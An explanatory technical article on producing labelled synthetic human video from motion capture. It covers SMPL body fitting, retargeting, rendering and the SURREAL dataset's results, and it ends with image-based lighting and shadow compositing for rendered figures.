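# Synthetic human video made from motion capture, for training and testing vision models

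## How recorded movement becomes labelled video

Synthetic human video shows people who exist only as 3D computer models. When it is made from motion capture (mocap), the models' movement comes from recordings of real performers. Computer vision researchers use this video to train and test action recognition systems, which assign a label such as "jogging" to a clip, and pose and shape estimators, which recover a person's 3D body from an image or video.

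These vision models learn from labelled examples, and labelling real footage takes a lot of work. A person can click on the knee in a photograph but can't tell by looking how far each point of the thigh is from the camera. *Learning from Synthetic Humans* (Varol, Romero and colleagues, 2017) calls manual labelling of 3D pose, depth and motion impractical. A renderer computes these quantities anyway to draw the picture.

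To make a labelled clip, a production team records a performer's movement, fits a digital body to the recording, often transfers the movement to other bodies, dresses the figure, places it in a scene with lights and a camera, and renders the video. Errors in early steps carry through to the finished video, so if a foot slides across the studio floor in the recording, the figure's foot also slides across the ground in the video.

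### Recording a performer

Optical motion capture, the most precise and most common method, uses reflective markers on the body and infrared cameras around it. One camera gives only the direction of a marker, so the system needs a clear view from two cameras to triangulate its position. Ordinary movement blocks that view, as Qian, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenMoCap*. When a performer bends forward, the marker on the back stays visible, but those on the chest and abdomen are hidden.

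*DirtyMoCap* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with marker data. The layout of markers on the body may be unknown or differ between studios. Markers drop out. A marker that comes back into view may carry a new label, so that a wrist marker, for example, is then tracked as an elbow. Measurement noise produces stray points where no marker exists. Data from commercial systems still often needs a good deal of cleaning by hand.

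Software can fill many of the gaps, but developers have usually trained it on recordings from which they deleted markers at random. Qian and colleagues compared such data with a real collection and found that real gaps last longer and affect neighbouring markers at the same time, so any method that infers a marker from the ones beside it fails. They made more realistic training data by tracing a line from each virtual camera to each marker and checking whether the body blocked it. Their system, which also uses the joints in its inference, reduced errors in joint position and rotation by more than 27% compared with the best earlier method.

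Some movements can dislodge the markers used to record them. *Human Pose Estimation in Trampoline Gymnastics* (Drolet-Roy, Nogues and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of three elite trampolinists, each wearing 95 markers, captured by 18 cameras at 200 frames per second. Some markers came off in the air, and an average of 59 remained usable after filtering.

Markerless systems, which estimate movement from ordinary video, avoid that problem but have others. *StayStill* (2026), which presents an animation collection, acknowledges that foot sliding, jitter and self-penetration (body parts passing through each other) are usually more frequent in markerless recordings than in those from capture suits. Faulty clips were removed by hand, but the paper warns that some sliding and self-penetration may remain because both are hard to detect. *CleanMDM* (2026), which presents a system for repairing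 motion, simulates similar faults: jitter, floating (the whole body drifts up or down), foot sliding and slow horizontal drift.

### A surface that follows a skeleton

Marker positions don't provide a body surface to render, so the team needs a rigged character, which consists of a surface and a movable skeleton. The surface is a mesh of small polygons whose corners are called vertices. Skinning is the rule that moves the vertices when the bones turn.

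The most widely used rule, linear blend skinning, ties each vertex to several bones at once. Every bone has a weight for that vertex; the weights are never negative and add up to one, as *Real-time volumetric rendering of dynamic humans* (2023) sets out. The software works out where the vertex would land if it followed each bone rigidly, then takes the weighted average:

v′ = w₁G₁v + w₂G₂v + …

Here v is the vertex in the rest pose, w₁ is its weight for bone 1, and G₁ is the rotation and shift of bone 1 from its rest pose.

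Take a straight arm on a grid in centimetres, with the elbow joint at (0, 0), the upper arm to the left and the forearm to the right. A vertex on the underside of the elbow sits at (2, −4). Its weight is 0.7 for the forearm and 0.3 for the upper arm. The forearm now swings up by 90 degrees. Following the forearm alone, the vertex would land at (4, 2). Following the upper arm, which has not moved, it would stay at (2, −4). The blend is

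0.7 × (4, 2) + 0.3 × (2, −4) = (3.4, 0.2).

The vertex began 4.5 cm from the joint and ends 3.4 cm from it, whereas a real elbow does not lose a quarter of its thickness when it bends. The skin sinks towards the joint because blend skinning averages two positions on an arc, and the point halfway between them falls inside the arc. *SMPL* (Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) mentions the "taffy" and "bowtie" shapes for which plain blend skinning is notorious.

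Their own model, SMPL (Skinned Multi-Person Linear model), keeps blend skinning, since game engines support it, and corrects the mesh beforehand:

M(β, θ) = W( T̄ + Bₛ(β) + Bₚ(θ), J(β), θ, w )

T̄ is an average body in the rest pose, with 6,890 vertices. The shape parameters β are a short list of numbers describing a person's build. Each number scales one of the main ways in which bodies differ, which Loper and colleagues extracted from about 3,800 body scans. Bₛ(β) converts these numbers into an offset for every vertex. The pose parameters θ are 72 numbers, three for the rotation at each of 23 joints and three for the orientation of the whole body. Bₚ(θ) adds pose-dependent offsets learned from 1,786 scans of 40 people in varied poses, including a correction for the sunken elbow. J(β) places the joints to suit the person's build, because a tall body has its hips and knees in different places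 from a short one. Finally, the skinning function W rotates the vertices around those joints using the weights w, with at most four body parts influencing any vertex.

SMPL cannot bend its fingers or move its face. In *Expressive Body Capture*, Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues (2019) introduced SMPL-X, which can do both. It has 10,475 vertices and 54 joints, including the jaw, eyeballs and fingers, and adds an offset for facial expression, Bₑ(ψ), to SMPL's formula. In the standard setting, SMPL-X describes a person with 119 numbers: 75 for the rotation of the body, eyes and jaw, 24 for the hands, 10 for shape and 10 for expression.

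### Fitting the body to the markers

Conventional mocap software reduces the markers to a skeleton. Loper, Mahmood and Black (2014) argued in *MoSh* that standard marker sets also carry information about how the body's surface moves, which is lost in that reduction. They suggested that this loss explains why mocap animation is so often criticised as lifeless. MoSh estimates the performer's shape and pose together, directly from the markers.

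*AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the method around SMPL and called it MoSh++. In the first stage, the software takes 12 random frames of a performer and searches for one body shape, a pose for each frame and a position on the body for each marker that together bring virtual markers as close as possible to the recorded ones. It assumes that markers sit about 9.5 mm off the skin. In the second stage, it keeps the shape and marker positions fixed and solves for the pose and soft-tissue movement frame by frame, starting each time from the previous solution. A smoothness term reduces jitter.

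A further term penalises unlikely poses, and it matters most when markers are missing. MoSh++ multiplies the term's weight by a factor that rises linearly from 1 when no markers are missing to 3.5 when all are. If the foot markers are missing, the software relies more on typical foot poses. The result looks plausible but may not match what the performer did.

Mahmood and colleagues checked the fit against 3D scans recorded at the same time as the markers. With a standard set of 46 markers, the fitted surface was on average 7.3 mm from the scan when soft tissue was included, compared with 10.2 mm for the original MoSh. The check used three people performing 30 motions and could not cover finger positions because no reference data existed for them.

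They then ran MoSh++ on 15 existing mocap collections, whose marker sets ranged from 37 to 91 markers, checked the results by eye for swapped and mislabelled markers, and corrected or held back the bad ones. The resulting dataset, AMASS, contains 11,451 motions by 346 people, about 42 hours in all, in one format. Many of the original studios put no markers on the hands. In those recordings, MoSh++ keeps the hands in an average pose throughout.

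The method has limits with violent movement. For the trampoline recordings, Drolet-Roy and colleagues tried SOMA, a later tool that labels markers automatically, and got physically implausible joint angles. Their own procedure first discards markers that stand still, have large measurement errors or do not rise and fall with the rest of the body. Over four sequences, its average distance from marker to fitted surface was 16 to 28 mm, against 31 to 41 mm for SOMA. Both ranges are well above the errors from MoSh++ in the laboratory, though the two teams measured different distances.

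Wang and colleagues do without the marker layout. Their network converts any cloud of markers into 113 fixed reference points, 52 on joints and 61 on the skin, and then fits the body to those points. The skin points capture rotations that joint positions miss, such as a forearm twisting about its own axis while the elbow and wrist stay in place.

### Transferring the movement to other bodies

A dataset whose figures all had the builds of a few performers would be of limited use, so producers apply one recording to many bodies. Transferring recorded movement to a skeleton with different proportions is called retargeting. A crude way to do this with SMPL is to keep the pose parameters θ and change the shape parameters β.

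Joint angles do not record contact. If a performer stands with hands on hips, the same arm angles will push the hands inside a wider torso or leave them hovering beside a narrower one. *Skinned Motion Retargeting with Spatially Adaptive Interaction Guidance* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes these errors as missing contacts, unintended contacts and interpenetration, and treats them as a loss of meaning as well as visual quality, since touch is often central to a gesture. *STaR* (2025) also identifies linear blend skinning as a major cause of interpenetration, because it does not let the body give way where its parts press together, as a real body would.

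Feet have a similar problem. Longer legs at the same joint angles take longer steps, so the planted foot slides if the pelvis keeps its recorded path. *Retargeting Motions to Diverse Skeletons via Learnable Flattening* (2026) still describes sliding and sinking into the ground as a common issue for methods based on deep learning. It penalises any movement of a joint that is touching the ground in the source motion. Corrections can also interfere with one another. In *ReConForM* (2025), a term that holds the foot at floor height throughout a contact makes the foot slide horizontally, so the result is a compromise between that term and a second one that limits sliding.

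Dataset makers have transferred motion to new bodies in different ways. Varol and colleagues judged automatic retargeting from one skeleton to another too unreliable, so they fitted SMPL to the raw markers with MoSh and then swapped in random body shapes. Black, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *BEDLAM*, found that large bodies intersected themselves when animated with motion recorded from other people. They adjusted the pose in every frame to reduce the intersection, then smoothed the motion because the adjustments could make it jittery. They say the procedure does not guarantee natural movement. Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025), in *BEDLAM2.0*, used a retargeting tool in the Unreal game engine that shifts the pelvis to suit the new leg length, which limits foot sliding.

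The hands in AMASS do not move, so both teams also added finger movements from other collections. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the fingers do not match what the body is doing, but consider the result realistic enough to train on.

### Dressing the figure and setting the scene

The fitted body has no clothes, hair or shoes. It can be dressed by painting clothing onto the skin as a texture or, with more work, by simulating separate garments as cloth. Tesch and colleagues point out that bare feet make rendered people look different from people in most real footage, and that without a sole the figure stands at the wrong height above the ground.

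The surroundings can be a full 3D environment or an HDRI, a panoramic photograph that records true light intensities and serves as both backdrop and light source. The figure cannot cast a shadow on photographed ground, so it needs an invisible surface under its feet, called a shadow catcher, to receive the shadow.

The movement and the setting come from different sources, so they may not match. If a performer sat on a studio chair, for example, the figure in a rendered street will sit on air. Tesch and colleagues therefore left out sitting and stair climbing. They also cut the T-pose, with arms held out to the sides, that many performers hold at the start or end of a recording. To put several people in one scene, Black and colleagues mapped each figure's path on the ground and placed the paths so that they did not cross. This prevents collisions, but it also means that the figures don't react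 to one another.

The last choices concern the camera: where it stands, what focal length it has, and whether it moves.

### Rendering

Rendering programs turn the scene into pixels in one of two main ways. A rasteriser works out which pixels each polygon in the scene covers and keeps the nearest polygon at each pixel. This is fast, but effects that involve two surfaces, such as shadows and reflections, need separate techniques. A ray tracer follows a line from each pixel into the scene until it hits something, then follows further lines from there towards the lights and other surfaces. The same procedure produces shadows and reflected light, but it takes much more computation. Producers can combine the two methods. Black and colleagues used Unreal's rasteriser to produce more than five images a second, at 1280 by 720 pixels, on a single graphics card. Tesch and colleagues added ray-traced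 shadows for panoramas taken in direct sun.

Fast limbs blur in real video because the camera's shutter stays open for a moment. A renderer produces a sharp image of a single instant, so Black and colleagues added blur by rendering seven moments within each exposure and merging them into one frame. If a hand moves at 3 metres per second and the shutter stays open for a sixtieth of a second, the hand travels 5 cm and the seven samples lie less than a centimetre apart, close enough to look like a continuous blur. A much faster hand would begin to show as separate images.

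Some teams render the picture in layers. In *Exploring the Impact of Rendering Method and Motion Quality on Model Performance*, Panev, Kim and colleagues (2024) rendered the character, the object in its hand, the foreground and the background separately in the 3D program Blender, then combined them. They could reuse a finished background with another character, which saved a great deal of computing time.

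### Where the labels come from

A render pass is one run of the renderer over a scene to produce one kind of image. Besides the colour image, Blender can output several others that artists normally use for effects. Varol and colleagues turned them into labels:

| Render pass | Usual purpose | Label it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Telling surfaces apart | Which body part each pixel shows |
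| Velocity | Motion blur | Optical flow: how far each pixel's content moves between frames |
| Depth | Fog and lens blur | Distance from the camera at each pixel |
| Normal | Shading | Direction in which the surface faces |

Joint positions need no render pass, because the program has already placed every joint to pose the body. It only has to save the coordinates and project them into the image. It can use the same geometry to work out whether each joint is visible. Drolet-Roy and colleagues gave each joint a code of 0 if it lay outside the image, 1 if something hid it, and 2 if it was visible.

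These labels match the rendered figure exactly, even where its movement differs from the performer's. If the fit bent a knee ten degrees too far, the knee has the same wrong angle in both the video and the label. Errors in recording and retargeting therefore make the movement less like that of real people but leave the labels correct. Other steps can introduce small discrepancies between the labels and the video. Black and colleagues rendered male and female versions of the body but stored the labels in a gender-neutral version, whose surface differs from the rendered one by 2.4 mm on average.

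A renderer cannot supply action labels, because it cannot distinguish one action from another, such as a wave from a call for help. Panev and colleagues marked by hand where each of eleven activities began and ended in their motion capture sequences. Every video rendered from a marked sequence inherits those marks, whatever the body, place or viewpoint, so the videos do not have to be labelled one by one.

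### Measuring success, and the domain gap

Researchers usually measure action recognition by top-1 accuracy, the percentage of clips for which the system ranks the correct label first.

To score how well a system outlines body parts, researchers use intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. Varol and colleagues average this score over 14 body parts.

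The standard measure of error in 3D pose is MPJPE, the mean distance in millimetres between estimated and true joint positions after aligning the two skeletons at the pelvis. PA-MPJPE first rotates and scales the estimate to best fit the true pose, so an estimate with every limb correctly bent but the whole body tilted would have a high MPJPE but a PA-MPJPE of zero. On 3DPW, a set of real videos, Black and colleagues list HMR, an early neural network for the task, at 130 mm on MPJPE and 76.7 mm on PA-MPJPE, so a good part of its error was in orientation and size.

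All these scores depend on the training data. The domain gap is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on one kind of video, such as rendered, and tested on another, such as real. If a model trained on real clips labels 80% of real test clips correctly, and the same model trained on rendered clips labels 65% of them correctly, the gap is 15 points. Comparing how the model trained on rendered clips scores on real and rendered tests gives a different figure, which is often less useful because the rendered test may be easier.

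Rendered video has two uses, and the gap matters differently in each. In the more common one, a model trains on synthetic video and is tested on real video, sometimes after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, usually real dataset). In a recent trampoline project, Drolet-Roy and colleagues rendered 3,624 images of two athletes' routines, fine-tuned an existing pose estimator, and tested it on 556 hand-labelled real images of other athletes. With the views of eight cameras combined, their best model's MPJPE was 46.1 mm (42.7%) lower than the original's. The improvement cannot be credited to the rendered images alone, because the training data also included real photographs of extreme sports poses, but each set raised 2D accuracy when used without the other.

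Rendered video can also be used to test a model trained on real video. The researcher can repeat a clip exactly and change only the clothing, or only the camera. Tesch and colleagues mention two earlier projects used only for evaluation, one of which, STAGE, generates images of the same pose with different clothing or body mass. The domain gap makes the results harder to interpret, because a low score on rendered clips may reflect a weakness that would also appear on real ones, or only the difference between rendered and real video. Comparing two rendered versions of the same clip removes much of that doubt, provided that the unrealistic rendering affects both scores equally.

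## SURREAL: motion-captured bodies rendered over photographs

Researchers had rendered people to train vision models before 2017, but they usually labelled the colour images only with joint positions. For the SURREAL dataset (Synthetic hUmans foR REAL tasks), Varol and colleagues rendered 6.5 million frames in 67,582 short clips, and labelled every frame with depth, body parts and optical flow as well as joint positions. Of the 275 GB listed in the notes to the released code, *Learning from Synthetic Humans (SURREAL)* (2017), the videos take up 3.3 GB and the depth and flow maps more than 260 GB.

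### The recipe

The movement came from a public motion capture database at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), with more than 2,000 sequences and over ten hours of marker recordings. Varol's team fitted SMPL to the markers, then gave each figure the body shape of a randomly chosen person from CAESAR, the collection of body scans used to build SMPL. They approximated each shape with ten numbers. According to the code notes, a few malformed bodies, or "monster shapes", are still in the data.

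The team rendered each sequence three times and cut it into overlapping clips, most of them 100 frames long. Each clip had a new body, outfit, lighting, background and viewpoint, and only the pose changed within a clip.

Each figure's clothing is a texture, a flat image wrapped around the body surface. It shows the colours and folds of a shirt, but the surface keeps the shape of a bare body, so a skirt cannot swing and a jacket has no thickness. Of the 930 textures, 772 came from scans of people in ordinary clothes, and these appear in 80% of the data. The other 158 came from CAESAR, whose subjects wore tight uniform clothing with measuring markers stuck to it. The team painted out the markers. To protect the people scanned, they also replaced every face with one average face, tinted to match the person's skin.

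The camera stood still, about 8 metres from the figure. At the stated focal length and a resolution of 320 by 240 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall fills about 128 of the 240 rows, and a hand is little more than a dozen pixels long. The background is a single photograph of a kitchen, living room, bedroom or dining room, from a pool of 400,000. The program pasted the body on top without regard to what the photograph showed, so a figure can stand in mid-air above a dining table, and furniture never hides its legs.

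### Nine numbers for the light

The team lit the figure using spherical harmonics, a compact way of describing light that arrives from all directions. The light can be pictured as coming from the inner wall of a large hollow ball around the body, with some parts of the wall brighter than others. Spherical harmonics are a fixed series of brightness patterns on that wall, running from coarse to fine, and a weighted sum of them can reproduce any glow.

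The first pattern is ambient light, which comes evenly from all directions. The next three each make one side of the ball brighter than the opposite side: top and bottom, left and right, front and back. The other five add slightly finer variation. Each of the nine patterns has a coefficient, a number that sets its strength.

Nine are enough for a matte surface because each point on it collects light from half the ball at once, which blurs out fine detail. In 2001, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, showed that nine coefficients reproduce the light falling on such a surface with an average error of only 1%, provided that the light sources are far away. They also showed that the result is a simple polynomial. If (x, y, z) is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the skin, with z upwards, the light it receives is

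c₁ + c₂x + c₃y + c₄z + c₅xy + c₆yz + c₇xz + c₈(3z² − 1) + c₉(x² − y²),

where each c is one coefficient multiplied by a fixed constant. Suppose that c₁ is 0.8, c₄ is 0.3 and the rest are zero. The top of a shoulder, which faces straight up, gets 1.1. The chest faces forwards and gets 0.8, and the underside of the chin gets 0.5.

Varol's team drew the lighting coefficients at random between −0.7 and 0.7, except that they kept ambient light at 0.5 or above and biased the vertical coefficient so that light came mostly from above. Blender didn't support this kind of lighting, so they wrote their own shader, a small program that computes a surface's colour.

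The polynomial depends only on which way the skin faces, so an arm held in front of the chest casts no shadow on it. The lighting is applied only to the body, so the floor gets no shadow either. The coefficients are random and unrelated to the photograph, so a figure may be bright on its left side in a room whose only window is on the right. Jang, Villegas and colleagues (2022), in *RiCS*, later trained a network to shade SURREAL's figures to suit the background.

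### Results on real images

Varol's team used the same network design for part segmentation and depth estimation. The segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 14 body parts or to the background. The depth network assigns each body pixel to one of 19 slices, each 45 mm thick, with the pelvis in the middle slice. They trained each network on real images only, on SURREAL only, or on SURREAL followed by fine-tuning on real images.

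The team had two labelled test sets of real images. Human3.6M is a large collection of video shot in a motion capture studio with four cameras. The team used five people for training and one for testing. The collection had no labels for the same 14 body parts, so the team fitted SMPL to the studio's marker data and projected the fitted bodies onto the frames. These ground-truth labels are therefore approximate. Freiburg Sitting People has 200 photographs of six people in a wheelchair, seen from the front. The team used two of these people for training and four for testing.

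| Training data | Human3.6M, IoU with background | Human3.6M, IoU for parts only | Freiburg, IoU for parts only | Human3.6M, depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 49.6% | 46.3% | 28.8% | 96.3 mm |
| SURREAL | 46.4% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 111.6 mm |
| SURREAL, then real | 57.1% | 54.3% | 59.6% | 90.0 mm |

IoU is intersection over union. The first column counts the background as a fifteenth region, which raises the scores by about three points, so the parts-only column is the one to compare with the Freiburg scores.

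On Human3.6M, the network trained on real video scored higher overall than the one trained on SURREAL. Its training videos had the same room, cameras and list of actions as the test videos, and there were plenty of frames, but they showed only a few different people. In the example images, this network drew the border between shoulder and upper arm exactly where the T-shirt sleeve ended. Varol and colleagues conclude that it had learned to find skin colour instead of the arm. The network trained on SURREAL, which has hundreds of outfits, did not make this mistake.

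On Freiburg, the network trained on real images saw only two people, so it overfitted and did badly on the other four. Its IoU for the torso was 24.9%, against 65.6% for the network trained on SURREAL. Fine-tuning the SURREAL network on the same two people for 200 steps raised its average from 40.1% to 59.6%. Most body parts presumably improved, but the head, already at 73%, did not. The upper legs went from 39.4% to 65.4%, which would make sense if SURREAL had few bodies seated facing the camera, with the thighs pointing towards it. With an extra layer that produced full-size output, the fine-tuned network reached 68.8%, ahead of the previous best of 64.1%, which had been achieved using some 2,800 additional hand-labelled photographs.

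Jang and colleagues did not reproduce SURREAL's advantage over real data on Freiburg. When they retrained the full-size version of the network, it scored 49.8% after training on the two real people alone and 27.1% after training on SURREAL alone, the reverse of the original order. On Unite the People, a more varied collection, they used only 3% of the real training images, or about 170, and got 40.9% from those and 11.0% from SURREAL. Training on SURREAL and then fine-tuning on real images still gave the best results, 66.0% on Freiburg and 48.5% on Unite the People. Whether rendered figures alone beat a handful of photographs therefore seems to depend on details of the training, but both teams found that fine-tuning helped.

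The depth errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, which weight large mistakes more heavily than a plain average would. SURREAL alone did worst, which Varol and colleagues attribute to a mismatch in scale between the training and test figures and to body parts that were hard to tell apart. Scale can't be the main reason, because the gap between real data and SURREAL widened from 15 mm to 23 mm when they stretched and shifted each prediction to best fit the true depth. The errors themselves fell to 75.2 mm for real data and 98.1 mm for SURREAL. Fine-tuning helped most at the joints, where the error was 122.6 mm with real training data alone and 92.9 mm with both.

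The team also ran the networks on MPII Human Pose, a set of varied everyday photographs with no part or depth labels, and judged the output by eye. The networks handled some cases that were absent from their training data, such as legs hidden behind an object and a loose dress, which one network labelled as torso. They failed when people stood close together or the viewpoint was extreme.

### Amount of data, clothing and motion

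In the first of three smaller experiments that varied the training set, the team trained on between 0.01% and 10% of the clips, and on all of them. Accuracy rose quickly with more clips and then levelled off, and the team judged 1% of the clips, about 55,000 frames, to be enough. They attributed this to repetitive motion capture and the lack of variety in the Human3.6M test. The training schedule may be another reason. Even with the full dataset, their standard run of 50,000 steps with six images each used at most 300,000 images, under 6% of the available frames.

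To test the effect of clothing, the team held the number of clips at 100 and used 1, 10 or 100 outfits. More outfits gave better results on both tasks. The effect shrank after fine-tuning on Human3.6M, which the team attributes to the training and test footage sharing a room. They also note that one test subject is too few to judge the effect of clothing.

In the third and most informative experiment, the team rendered new figures with motion from Human3.6M's own recordings instead of CMU's, and again tested on the real Human3.6M videos. IoU rose from 42.8% to 48.1%, and the depth error fell from 2.57 slices (about 116 mm) to 2.44 (about 110 mm). The lower IoU is almost the same as SURREAL's parts-only score in the table, so the two tests probably use the same scale. If they do, training on rendered figures with the right movements worked better than training on real video, which scored 46.3%,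 despite the figures' painted clothes and mismatched light. Much of real video's advantage on this test would then have come from its poses. However, Varol and colleagues do not specify whether they left out the test subject's own recordings. Including them would have given the network an unfair preview of the test.

### The score on rendered images

On SURREAL's own test set, the network trained on SURREAL scored 69.1% for part segmentation and had a depth error of 72.9 mm. The test set had 12,528 frames, with motion from 30 performers, and its performers, body shapes, clothes and backgrounds were all absent from the training set. Most of the errors came from unusual poses such as crawling, from extreme close-ups and from the tiny hands.

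The same network scored 42.9% on Human3.6M and 40.1% on Freiburg, 26 to 29 points below its 69.1% on rendered images. The rendered score shows that the network could learn the task and apply it to new figures generated the same way. The drop can't be attributed to unrealistic images alone, because the real tests also differ from SURREAL in their poses, cameras and labels. Changing only the source of the motion recovered about five points on Human3.6M, a fifth of the drop. The network trained on real Human3.6M video also scored far below 69.1%, even though it didn't have to move from rendered to real images.

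A single figure for SURREAL's domain gap would mean very little, because the gap varies with the test set and the experiment. For part segmentation, measured as in the first section by comparing two kinds of training data on the same real test, the gap is 3.4 points on Human3.6M. On Freiburg, it is minus 11.3 points in the original experiment and plus 22.7 in the rerun by Jang and colleagues.

### What later datasets changed

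Varol and colleagues listed the open problems: several people in one picture, extreme poses, occlusion and contact with objects. They also wanted the figure's position and lighting to suit the room in the background.

Other teams addressed these limitations separately. *Learning to Train with Synthetic Humans* (2019) put several figures in each image, used more varied scenes than SURREAL's indoor rooms, and restyled the figures so that their colours and lighting blended in. AGORA, a set of still images, replaced painted bodies with detailed scans of clothed people. BEDLAM added simulated clothing and hair to moving figures. *Gen4D* (2025) credits BEDLAM as the first work to reach state-of-the-art accuracy in 3D pose and shape with networks trained on synthetic data, whereas earlier datasets had to be combined with real images for the best results. *UnrealPose* (2026) includes SURREAL among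 those earlier datasets, citing its simplified textures and shading.

In *From Frames to Sequences*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the closest recent counterpart to SURREAL, keeping Blender and recorded motion but changing most of the rest. They assembled about 200,000 characters from separate bodies, tops, bottoms and shoes, animated them with AMASS, and had the camera follow and circle them. They trained on still images first and then on video, with a penalty for predictions that flicker between frames. On Hi4D, a set of real recordings of people in close contact, their larger model had the lowest root-mean-square depth error of the 15 models compared. All their depth labels were synthetic, but the network started from DINOv3, a general image model trained on real pictures.

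SURREAL's two tasks, depth estimation and part segmentation, have since come to rely on different sources of labels. For depth, rendered people have become a standard source. Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, trained models for depth, surface direction and foreground outlines entirely on synthetic data and applied them to real photographs. Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Sapiens2*, first trained a network on a billion unlabelled real images of people, then trained it to estimate depth using only rendered figures. For part segmentation, which people can label by hand, they used photographs, increasing the number of labelled real images to 20,000. Their largest model scored 82.5% IoU over 29 classes on their own test set of 5,000 real images.

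## Lighting and shadows for a rendered person in a photographed scene

SURREAL's figures look pasted onto their backgrounds, partly because their lighting is random and they cast no shadows. A method for fixing both problems has existed since 1998. An artist records the real light at the place where the figure will stand, lights the figure with it, and copies the figure's shadow onto the photographed ground. This makes the picture look more realistic to people, but researchers have done far less to test whether it also makes the picture more useful for training a vision model.

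### Lighting a figure with a panorama

*Rendering Synthetic Objects into Real Scenes* (Debevec, 1998) proposed lighting computer-generated objects with recordings of real light, a technique now known as image-based lighting. Until then, artists often measured the positions of a scene's lamps and windows and placed a virtual light at each, or photographed a grey ball in the scene and adjusted the virtual lights by eye. Both methods took a lot of manual work, and neither easily accounted for light reflected off walls, floors and ceilings.

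The first step is to capture the panorama. Debevec put a mirrored ball where the object would go and photographed the reflection, which shows almost the whole room. The camera also appears in the reflection, so he removed it by combining two views of the ball taken 90 degrees apart. The result is a light probe image, which has a pixel for every direction in the world (Debevec, 2002, *Image-Based Lighting*).

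A single exposure can't capture a scene's lighting, because a light source is often between a hundred and a million times as bright as the rest of the scene. An exposure that shows a wall properly turns a lamp into a flat white patch. Debevec took a series of exposures, from 1/4 to 1/10,000 of a second, and merged them into one image with true brightness values. He also lit the same objects with one of the exposures alone, in which the brightest areas had only about 2% of their true brightness. The matte objects came out so dark that he had to brighten the pictures several times over to compare them, and the colours and shadows were still wrong.

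The second step is to wrap the panorama around the 3D scene, like a picture on the inside of a huge ball, and the third is to render the figure. For each visible point on the skin, the renderer adds up the light from every patch of the panorama:

light received = sum of (L × V × cos θ × size of patch)

L is the brightness of the patch. V is 1 if the straight path from the skin to the patch is clear and 0 if something blocks it. θ is the angle between the direction to the patch and the direction the skin faces, so light that arrives at a shallow angle counts for less, and patches behind the surface don't count at all. The size is the area the patch takes up as seen from the skin.

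SURREAL's nine-number lighting has no visibility term V, so the body can't cast shadows on itself. When the sum includes V, an arm in front of the chest blocks the bright patch that contains the sun, so the chest behind it goes dark. A renderer can also follow the blocked path to the arm and add the light the arm reflects onto the chest. Simulating such bounces is called global illumination.

### Copying the shadow onto the photograph

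The renderer needs a stand-in for the photographed ground on which the person's shadow can fall, in the right position and with roughly the right colour and material. Debevec divided the scene into three parts: the distant surroundings, which only give off light; the nearby surfaces, whose appearance the new object changes; and the object itself. For a person in a street, the nearby surface is usually a flat patch of pavement.

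Pasting the rendered pavement into the photograph would leave a visible border, because a stand-in of one uniform colour does not have the stains and joints of the real one. Debevec therefore rendered it twice, with and without the object, and transferred only the change:

final = photograph + (stand-in with person − stand-in without person)

Far from the person, the two renders are identical, so the photograph is unchanged. In the shadow, the difference between the renders is negative, so the ground darkens. The difference can also be positive, for instance where a red coat reflects light onto the pavement. The person's pixels come directly from the render.

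Suppose that a pixel of sunlit pavement has a brightness of 0.60 in the photograph. The stand-in has 0.50 at the same spot, of which 0.30 comes from the sun and 0.20 from the rest of the sky. The person blocks the sun, which leaves 0.20. The new pixel is

0.60 + (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.30.

Debevec also gave a second version, which transfers the proportion instead of the difference:

final = photograph × (stand-in with person ÷ stand-in without person)

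For the same pixel, this gives

0.60 × (0.20 ÷ 0.50) = 0.24.

The answers differ because the stand-in is darker than the real pavement. If only its reflectance is wrong, the real pavement is 1.2 times as bright as the stand-in in both sun and shade, so the correct value is 1.2 × 0.20, or 0.24. The ratio cancels the error. The additive formula subtracts 0.30 however dark the real ground is, so a paving stone with a brightness of 0.20 would get an impossible value of −0.10, compared with 0.08 using the ratio. The ratio becomes unreliable where the stand-in is almost black, because it divides by a number close to zero. Both formulas need pixel values proportional to light, so ordinary image files have to be decoded first.

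Debevec credits two earlier systems with the idea of adding an object's effect as a change to the original picture. Those systems needed an approximate model of the entire scene and hand measurements of its lights, whereas his method needed to model only the nearby surfaces.

Current 3D programs offer the technique as a ready-made shadow catcher. OTOY's *Shadow Catcher Material* is transparent except where a shadow falls on it. Maxon's *Shadow Catcher* stores the shadow in the image's alpha channel, which records how opaque each pixel is. Another program can then lay the shadow over the photograph as a black layer. In the pavement example, the layer would be 60% opaque and let 40% of the brightness through, so the pavement's brightness of 0.60 would again fall to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. A black layer can only darken the photograph, so the red tint from the coat is lost. According to the Maxon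 manual, the tool ignores global illumination, and the artist must match the lighting to the photograph.

### What a shadow shows

In a single picture, a foot 20 cm above the ground can look the same as a foot planted a little farther from the camera. The shadow tells them apart. It meets a planted foot, but a raised foot's shadow falls some way off, at a distance of

height of foot ÷ tan(height of the sun in degrees).

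When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a foot raised 20 cm off the ground casts its shadow 35 cm from the point directly beneath it. The shadow's direction shows where the sun is, and its length compared with the person's height shows how high the sun is.

A shadow also gives a second view of the body, because its outline is the silhouette seen from the light's position. An image taken from the front shows little of how far an arm reaches forward, but when the sun is low and to one side, the arm's shadow on the ground can show that reach in profile.

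In *Learning Projective Shadow Textures for Neural Rendering of Human Cast Shadows*, Einabadi, Guillemaut and Hilton (2023) trained a network to draw a person's shadow from their silhouette in the camera image and the positions of the camera and light. They made a dataset for this, 3DVHshadow, with 311 digital people for training and 107 for testing, walking in various styles. Each of its roughly 24,400 training and 8,400 test entries contains a picture of the person, a mask of the silhouette and a mask of the shadow on the floor. Pose, camera and light position vary at random.

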